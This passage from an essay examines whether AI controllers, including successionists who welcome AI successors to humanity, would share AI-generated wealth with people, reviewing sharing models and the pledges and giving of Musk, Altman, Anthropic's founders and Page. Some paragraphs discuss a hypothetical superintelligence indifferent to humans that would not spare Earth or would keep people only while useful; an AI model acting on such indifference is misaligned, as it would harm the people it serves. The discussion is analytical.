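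Fair sharing could also leave people short, even under a controller who doesn't favour successors. Suppose the controller puts 5% of an economy 1,000 times larger than today's into a basic income. Divided among 8.3 billion humans, it pays $760,000 each. If 8.3 trillion digital minds have an equal claim, everyone gets about $760, which might keep a digital mind in luxury while a person starves. Unequal payments meant to benefit everyone equally would still favour the minds that are cheapest to keep. Shulman and Bostrom note that the money for a day of human life might instead buy a digital mind a year. The problem goes beyond the equal consideration of interests that Singer defends, because somebody has to decide how many claimants to create. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who makes a new mind to set aside enough money to support it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people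 could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, societies would surely restrict human reproduction in a similar way.

### Which controllers fit which case

Shiller, who rules out force, is the clearest example of a successionist who wants living people cared for during the change. A controller who agreed with him might secure decent lives for existing people before spending anything on successors. In the model, this would put a cheap floor under h. If people now alive lived another 45 years on average, paying each of them $10,000 a year for life would cost about $3.7 quadrillion, or 3% of one year's output in an economy 1,000 times larger than today's. Sutton's remark that change should be voluntary has a similar effect, since people who are free to refuse can ask for terms. Neither view offers much protection to people born later.

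Indifferent controllers have a w of zero, and it is easy to overestimate how many successionists are indifferent. A person can accept the end of the human species and still be unwilling to let a neighbour go hungry. Critch's estimate that between 1% and 10% of AI developers accept human extinction therefore doesn't show how many would let living people starve.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it, explains the zero case in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. For an AI collecting the rest, letting that light through would be like Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, giving you $77. Arnault could afford it, but he doesn't send strangers $77 just because he can. Whether he gives the money depends almost entirely on whether he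 wants to.

Yudkowsky is writing about AIs, and his comparison is less worrying for human controllers because very few people have no feeling at all for others. But it would apply fully to a controller who handed all decisions to an AI that didn't care about humans. The example also leaves out the eight billion people who might each want $77 from Arnault. Together they would want about $600 billion, more than three times his fortune. Sparing Earth, by contrast, would mean giving up resources once to help everyone.

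"Humans are holding the universe back" can mean several things, with very different consequences for people's incomes. A controller might object only to human *control*, because people decide slowly and badly. That controller has no reason to withhold money, and might pay generously so that people accept the change. Another might object to human *consumption*, as in Shiller's argument that artificial creatures would get more well-being from the same resources. This is the model's first case, with no limit on successors' value, and people get at most w/s. Verdon praises energy capture and Faggella praises potentia, both of which can always increase, so their arguments also fit this case most naturally. But an argument about what is most valuable doesn't commit anyone to letting people go hungry.

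Finally, a controller might think that human *existence* makes the universe worse. Then w is negative, and the controller would refuse to share even if sharing used no resources. Bostrom and colleagues limit their argument to aims with "a little support (and no direct opposition)", and this would be direct opposition. However, this view is misanthropy, which successionism doesn't imply.

### Reasons to share that don't require affection

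A controller with little or no concern for people might still have reasons to support them. Some of these reasons depend on the controller needing people, so they would weaken as AI improved, whatever the controller believed about successors.

One reason a controller might share is that it needs workers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an indifferent superintelligence could have a reason to treat people well, because people who expect to be robbed produce so little that there is nothing worth taking. Even an AI that enslaved people would feed them, educate them and provide medical care if this raised their output over time. The logic is sound and applies equally to a human controller, but it protects people only while their work is worth more than the resources they use. If a person's labour adds $3,000 a year, and the land, food and energy they use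 could earn $10,000 in other hands, a selfish controller does better without them. Yudkowsky notes that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but that this didn't save horses from slaughter when cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* adds that an AI with no use for human output would have little reason to steal. That might protect someone who owns a farm that no AI has a use for, but it doesn't provide an income for anyone who has only their labour to sell.

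Once people no longer earn wages, the controller gains nothing by giving them money to keep them as customers. If it gives people $10,000 and they spend it all in the controller's shops, it has given away $10,000 worth of goods. Voters can press the controller to share only while elections can change who is in charge. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, which shows that a government with a rich source of money can stay generous, but it was a democracy before it found oil and it still depends on its taxpayers.

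Other reasons to share still apply when the controller is a successionist and humans have lost their jobs. Moral uncertainty is probably the best of them, because it applies even to a sincere successionist. Suppose a controller is 95% sure that people don't matter compared with the successors, but thinks there is a 5% chance that they matter as much as most of us believe. Bostrom and colleagues mention one way to handle such doubts, a "moral parliament", in which imaginary delegates represent each view in proportion to its probability. In the simplest version, the pro-human delegates control 5% of the budget. In an economy 1,000 times larger, that is about $760,000 per person.

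Another method is to multiply each view's weight by its probability. A controller who was certain that people matter might have given them $10,000 each. Under this method, if successors' value has no limit, they get $500 each. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some methods would recommend spending everything on super-beneficiaries even if one thought this was unlikely to be the best use of the money. They find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans. That seems sensible, but a controller could choose a different method. It also isn't clear how much moral doubt affects what people do. Forethought observes that people don't generally act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality, and that politicians tend to pick advisers who already share their outlook. A controller could pick AI advisers the same way.

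People also have a claim to AI's gains because they bear its risks. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the danger of building it. Fairness requires that she also share the benefits if it goes well. A controller can accept this while thinking successors matter far more than the girl does, just as a factory owner can owe damages to neighbours without being fond of them. The argument is good, but nobody could force a controller to act on it.

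A more selfish reason to share is to keep the peace. Giving each person $10,000 would take 0.066% of output, a cheap way to avoid riots, sabotage or a coup. Believing that AI should succeed humanity doesn't weaken this reason, and a controller who wanted a smooth succession might value calm especially highly. Automated policing could weaken it, though. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a regime might then not even need other elites, and could keep more of the national output for itself.

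Controllers might also want to keep the peace with one another, and an agreement among them could help people a great deal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who care most about simulated copies of themselves, and a thousand times less about something they all value. If they agree to fund the shared good together, each gets a million times as much of it and ends up a thousand times better off by their own standards. Human welfare could be a shared good of this kind. Suppose 100 controllers each want a different sort of successor, and each cares enough about people to raise everyone's income to $100 a year. Acting separately, none would add more once the others had paid for that. If they all agreed to contribute, the model implies that they would raise everyone's income to $10,000. The agreement would achieve nothing if they all wanted the same successors,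 because spending on successors would then satisfy all the controllers too.

A successionist also has reason to share in order to set a precedent, because the successors may one day need protection themselves. Shulman and Bostrom expect companies to delete outdated digital minds and replace them with newer editions that produce more from the same hardware. Anyone who cared about the first generation of successors would want a rule that the strong provide for those they have overtaken, and could hardly exempt themselves from it. The controller might also need that rule's protection once machines become stronger than humans. But the precedent only helps if those machines respect it, and an AI that didn't care about humans would not treat the controller any better for having shared.

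These reasons are most useful to people while a future controller still needs their help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rivals who expect abundance should prefer cooperating to fighting over shares, and that valuable agreements often fail because one side can't prove it will keep its word. New technology for making and enforcing commitments might solve that problem. A company that still depended on workers and voters could then bind itself to pay everyone an income later, when doing so would cost it almost nothing.

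Such a promise would be hard to keep in force after digital minds outnumber people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is acceptable to engineer a mind to consent. Parents teach their children to respect their elders, but many people would object to genetically engineering children to do so.

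## What have AI leaders and successionists promised or done about sharing?

AI leaders have promised the public a great deal, paid out very little of it so far, and could break most of their promises without penalty. Among the declared successionists, Faggella, Sutton and Verdon don't appear to have argued for keeping AI's benefits from living people, but none of them has much to share. Page and Musk have a lot to share, and their giving habits are common among billionaires.

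A promise to share is most valuable when it specifies who will pay, how much and when, and when someone other than the giver can enforce it. Few of the promises below meet either condition.

### Musk's universal high income

At a White House meeting on 29 September 2026, Musk predicted that AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance and a "universal high income". *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also expected everyone to have better healthcare than he gets now. As 快科技's *马斯克放话：AI不会让大家失业 反而实现全民高收入* (2026) explains, a universal high income would be more generous than a universal basic income, a regular payment large enough to cover basic needs. Musk thinks output will grow so much that everyone could live far above that level, and he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, the same in 2023.

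Musk has also predicted an end to poverty, which he thinks will leave people with "no need to save money", according to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. These forecasts don't commit him or his companies to paying anybody. Even if he is right about output, somebody would still have to decide to share part of it. People who took his advice about saving would depend more on that decision than people who ignored it.

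In 2012, Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a public but not legally binding commitment by very rich people to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*, reports that Musk's foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, or about 0.05% of his estimated $812 billion fortune. More than $310 million of it went to another nonprofit he founded, which runs a school near Austin. Another $20 million went into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor a tax deduction at the start and lets them recommend grants later. Two gifts in Memphis, where xAI has its data centres, totalled $15.3 million and went towards fighting poverty and treating patients.

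American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. This gives the tax authorities some power over money that Musk has already donated, but no comparable rule applies to the rest of his fortune. 观察者网's *马斯克捐了4亿美元，3.1亿进了自家* (2026) relays a finding that Musk's foundation had missed the minimum for several years and was about $400 million behind at the end of 2024. The foundation can make up the shortfall by giving to Musk's other nonprofits.

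Musk has reasons for giving little that have nothing to do with AI successors. According to The Economist's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), he regards his companies as his great contribution to humanity. He has endorsed the view that many charities do more harm than good, and he led the dismantling of the US government's aid agency. He has complained that it is very hard to give money away in a way that really does good. That is often true of charities, but much less true of a universal income, which pays everyone the same amount and so requires no judgement about who deserves it.

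### Altman's proposals and the OpenAI Foundation

Altman has been more specific. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by an annual tax on large companies and privately held land. Companies would pay 2.5% of their value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part. He estimated that within about a decade the fund could give 250 million Americans $13,500 each a year, nearly $3.4 trillion in total. Citizens would own a growing stake in the companies that were replacing their labour. Congress has not adopted the proposal, which would give nothing to people in other countries and depends on a government that can make those companies pay.

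Altman told *The Atlantic* in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough by themselves, Knight reports. He now favours public wealth funds, in which citizens hold a stake in AI's profits, or "universal basic compute", in which everyone gets a share of computing capacity to use or sell. A share of computing capacity could hold its value better than a fixed sum if demand for AI kept rising. But someone else would still own the data centre and could switch the computers off.

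The clearest case of money reaching people is a trial that Altman helped to fund. Starting in 2020, the research group OpenResearch paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, about $36 million altogether. Recipients spent much of the extra money on food, rent and transport, and worked slightly less than a comparison group. The payments came with no conditions and ended on schedule.

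In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter gives no figure or date, and nobody could use it to sue for a share of the gains.

OpenAI's first plan for investors, in 2019, came closer to a binding rule. It capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times their money, and anything above the caps was to go to the OpenAI nonprofit. This rule would have mattered most in the case that the cheap-sharing argument describes, because once every investor and employee had reached their cap, the nonprofit would have received every further dollar. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company and rights to more shares. The new arrangement gives the foundation a larger stake if OpenAI does moderately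 well, but if OpenAI comes to dominate the world economy, the foundation gets roughly a quarter of each further dollar instead of all of it.

Musk's lawsuit was partly an attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. He testified that he could have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", Quartz reports. OpenAI replied that he had been happy with a for-profit company when he expected to control it, and Musk conceded that his own AI company is also for-profit, according to Axios. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, have a better claim than Musk to act for the public. They negotiated conditions before letting OpenAI's restructuring go ahead.

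The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. It began the year with only $14 million and received its stake in the autumn, so it would be unfair to make much of the gap between those figures. Since then it has approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approved sum is about 0.6% of the stake. The foundation is not subject to the 5% rule that applies to Musk's foundation, because it is not a private foundation.

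The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial programmes on its website: curing diseases, making society more resilient to AI's risks, and helping communities benefit from AI. A cure for a common disease could easily be worth more to people than a cheque, but none of the three programmes would replace a lost wage.

### The pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their holdings at about $99 billion in October, which meant the pledge could be worth about $79 billion. When the company sold shares to the public a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the sale price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

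The founders would sacrifice little by keeping this promise. If 80% of their shares is worth $112 billion, the remaining 20% is worth $28 billion, an average of $4 billion for each of the seven. That makes the pledge a fairly good small-scale test of the cheap-sharing argument, because hardly anything they could want for themselves depends on keeping the $112 billion.

The founders can still change their minds. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the pledges in a filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no recipients or dates. For now, the founders mostly couldn't pay even if they wanted to, because they have agreed not to sell their shares for up to a year. We therefore can't yet judge from the lack of payments whether they meant it. Pollard reports that Amodei and a fellow founder, Jared Kaplan, were discussing which charities do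 the most good when they were doctoral students. That is some evidence of sincerity, though it rests only on Kaplan's recollection.

Anthropic has gone further than its founders. It has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary with no timetable for giving anything away. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion more. Canelakes also lists smaller cash commitments, including $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of that $50 million has gone to a food bank, a homeless shelter and similar causes.

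Amodei has also written, in an essay that Knight quotes, that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, long-term income support will probably be necessary, and that governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains. Anthropic would presumably be one of those companies. Unlike a personal pledge, such a tax would be enforceable and would bind Amodei's successors and competitors as well as him.

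### Page's philanthropy

Page has not signed the Giving Pledge. Business Insider's *LARRY PAGE* reports that in 2014 he told the interviewer Charlie Rose he would sooner leave his money to Musk than to a charity, because he admired Musk's plan to go to Mars and "back up humanity". About a year later, Page reportedly called Musk a speciesist in their quarrel. Whatever Page thought about digital life, his stated reason for passing over charities was that a company might do more to protect the human race.

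He does have a foundation, named after his father. For 2024, the Carl Victor Page Memorial Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* shows assets of $7.19 billion and grants of $285.3 million. It also shows a gift to at least one donor-advised fund whose spending the foundation or an insider could advise on. Impala, a database of grant-makers, lists about twenty grants that year, with two sponsors of such funds among the recipients. In 2022, nearly all the grant money went to donor-advised funds, and Inside Philanthropy's *By the Numbers, Google Founders' Philanthropies Are Now Peers to Legacy Giants* concluded that it was unclear how much of it, "if any", reached working charities.

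Nonprofit Quarterly's *Larry Page Makes a Good Case for the Regulation of Donor-Advised Funds* accused Page of using donor-advised funds to avoid public accountability. The accusation is reasonable, since foundations must disclose their grants, while these funds hide which donor paid for what. But the secrecy also makes it impossible to confidently call him stingy. He may have given large sums to poor people anonymously, or the money may still be in the funds.

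In November 2026, California put to a vote a one-time 5% tax on billionaires who had lived in the state on 1 January. Larry Page began cutting his ties to the state after campaigners proposed the tax, according to Lake's *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* (2026). On his fortune of $292 billion, the bill would have been about fifty times what his foundation gave away in 2024. Thiel also left before the cutoff. Brin moved to Nevada and spent more than $100 million opposing the tax, according to The American Bazaar's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now contributed over $100 million* (2026), whereas Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said he was "perfectly fine" with it. Page's move suggests that he would rather not be forced to share, but it doesn't prove that he is unwilling to, because a person may avoid a tax if they think they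 would spend the money better than the state.

| Promise or giver | Who could enforce it | Paid or transferred so far |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's universal high income | Nobody, since it is a forecast | Nothing |
| Musk's Giving Pledge | Nobody | About $1.4 billion in 2021–24 and nearly $400 million in 2025, much of the latter to his own nonprofit |
| Altman's American Equity Fund | The US government, if Congress passed it | Nothing; a separate trial paid about $36 million |
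| OpenAI's promise to benefit everyone | Two state attorneys general, in part | A $167 billion stake to the foundation, which has paid out several hundred million dollars |
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | Nobody | No payments reported; most shares still locked up |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board | Shares worth $74 billion, to a company Anthropic owns |
| Page | No public pledge to enforce | $285.3 million in 2024, partly to donor-advised funds |

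The OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Anthropic founders' pledge, the Public Benefit Fund and the employees' matched shares add up to about $430 billion. Even if everyone kept their word, dividing that equally among everyone alive would give each person a one-time payment of roughly $52. Today's pledges are evidence of willingness to share, but an income of $10,000 a year for everyone would still need a far larger economy.

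### Andreessen's objection to basic income

Andreessen opposes a universal income. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that it would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state", and that people are meant to be useful, productive and proud. His objection is based on human dignity and not on a wish to make room for successors.

Two economic claims in the manifesto make this position seem less harsh. One is that human wants are endless, so there will always be new jobs. The other is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. If both claims hold, people will have wages and cheap goods and won't need a transfer.

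Neither claim is reliable if one controller owns most of the AI. Endless wants create jobs for people only if people can meet some of those wants more cheaply than machines can. Nordhaus studied the American economy from 1948 to 2001, when competitors copied most inventions and forced prices down. A controller without rivals could keep far more than 2% of the gains. The dignity argument is also much weaker in a world without jobs, because going hungry is no more dignified than receiving a payment, and refusing people an income doesn't make them useful if nobody will hire them.

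He does not oppose giving as such. The manifesto lists welfare programmes among the things markets make affordable, and in 2012 he and his firm's other partners promised to give at least half of their income from venture capital to charity. A controller who shared his views might fund hospitals generously and still refuse to give people money directly.

### What declared successionists want done

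Faggella, who holds the most demanding form of the view, is also the most cautious about building a successor. He has argued for international governance of AGI and against an arms race to build it. This fits his requirement that a successor be conscious, since developers in a race are unlikely to check for consciousness. For now, he could support many of the same treaties as people who want humans to stay in charge forever, but they would disagree once somebody built an AI that met his standard.

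An international body strong enough to stop a race could become a controller. But governments would choose its leaders and would be very unlikely to choose Faggella. Poor countries with a vote could ask for a share of the gains in return for their agreement. His proposal could therefore do ordinary people some good, whatever he hopes will eventually happen to humanity.

Sutton distrusts central control. In talks in 2025, he said that people flourish through decentralised cooperation, and that calls for central control of AI resemble calls to control people because both come from fear. He accepts that cooperation sometimes fails and that societies need institutions to deal with cheats. In a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Verdon similarly warned against letting a few companies or a government monopolise AI. He wants many people to have capable models and computers.

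If Sutton and Verdon got their way, there would be no central controller whose private views about successors could decide whether everyone else could eat. That would protect people, but nobody would be responsible for paying them either. If machines did all the work and most people owned none, those people would have no income even if power were spread over ten thousand owners. Verdon might answer that people would own some machines if computers were cheap and models were free. Neither he nor Sutton seems to have explained how someone with nothing to sell would get a first share, and their dislike of central authority makes them unlikely to champion a world tax.

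None of the three has proposed a scheme for paying people. This is weak evidence of hostility, because most people who write about AI haven't proposed one either. Shiller comes closest to arguing that resources should go to artificial creatures, but he wants living people to be cared for while that happens.

### Does the belief predict giving?

Two cases with so much information missing can't show whether successionism affects giving. Page's successionism is known only at second hand, and his giving is largely hidden. Musk's giving is better documented, but his belief is no clearer. His gifts from 2021 to 2025 came before his bootloader post of October 2026, and for much of that period he was known as an opponent of Page's view. Successionism could explain his low giving in those years only if he already held it privately.

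Billionaires who have said nothing in favour of AI successors behave in similar ways. *We may never find out where it goes* (Lin, 2026) describes how Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, like Musk, have moved billions in shares into charities they control, and take the tax break years before the public may learn who benefits. Thiel, who hopes for a transformed humanity, left California when Page did. Anthropic's founders, who deny wanting AI to take over, have made the largest pledges in the industry but haven't paid them yet. If they do, the reason might be their long interest in effective charity rather than their views on AI succession.

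It is also hard to draw lessons from any of these people's behaviour because they all still live under laws, depend on employees and care about their reputations. A man who gives 0.05% of his fortune under those conditions might give less once nobody could criticise him, or more once he no longer needed shares to keep control of his companies.

### A fair test

Ordinary AI employees would make better research subjects than billionaires, because there are thousands of them and many are about to become rich. Most of Anthropic's staff will be free to sell or donate the bulk of their shares in spring 2027, so researchers could ask them now for their views on AI succession and record their donations later.

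Researchers would need to know which came first, the belief or the decision to keep the money, because someone who has decided to keep it may then take up a belief that excuses it. The survey would need to ask separately whether respondents expect AI to take over, whether they approve of that, and how much they care about people alive today. Answers would need to be anonymous, even to the employer. Researchers should count only money that has left the donor's control and gone to help living people, which excludes balances in donor-advised funds and grants to the donor's own projects. They should compare successionists with colleagues of similar wealth, age and length of service who had a similar interest in charity before joining the company.

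Finding enough successionists would be the hardest part. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme. Suppose that 50% of non-successionists give a substantial sum, and only 30% of successionists do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90 people

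If 1% to 10% of developers hold the view, as Critch's estimate would roughly suggest, researchers would have to question 900 to 9,000 developers to find 90 who hold it. That would require the cooperation of several companies.

Anthropic's donation matching could help test whether successionists would share more if sharing were cheaper. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, but only one for each that a newer employee pledges, so getting $100 to charity costs the first employee $25 and the second $50. Comparing the two groups directly would mislead because longer-serving staff are also richer, but researchers could offer extra matches to randomly chosen employees in both. If successionists gave much more to people when giving became cheaper, that would support the hope that a successionist in control would share once sharing cost almost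 nothing. If only their colleagues gave more, the low cost of sharing would be much less reassuring.
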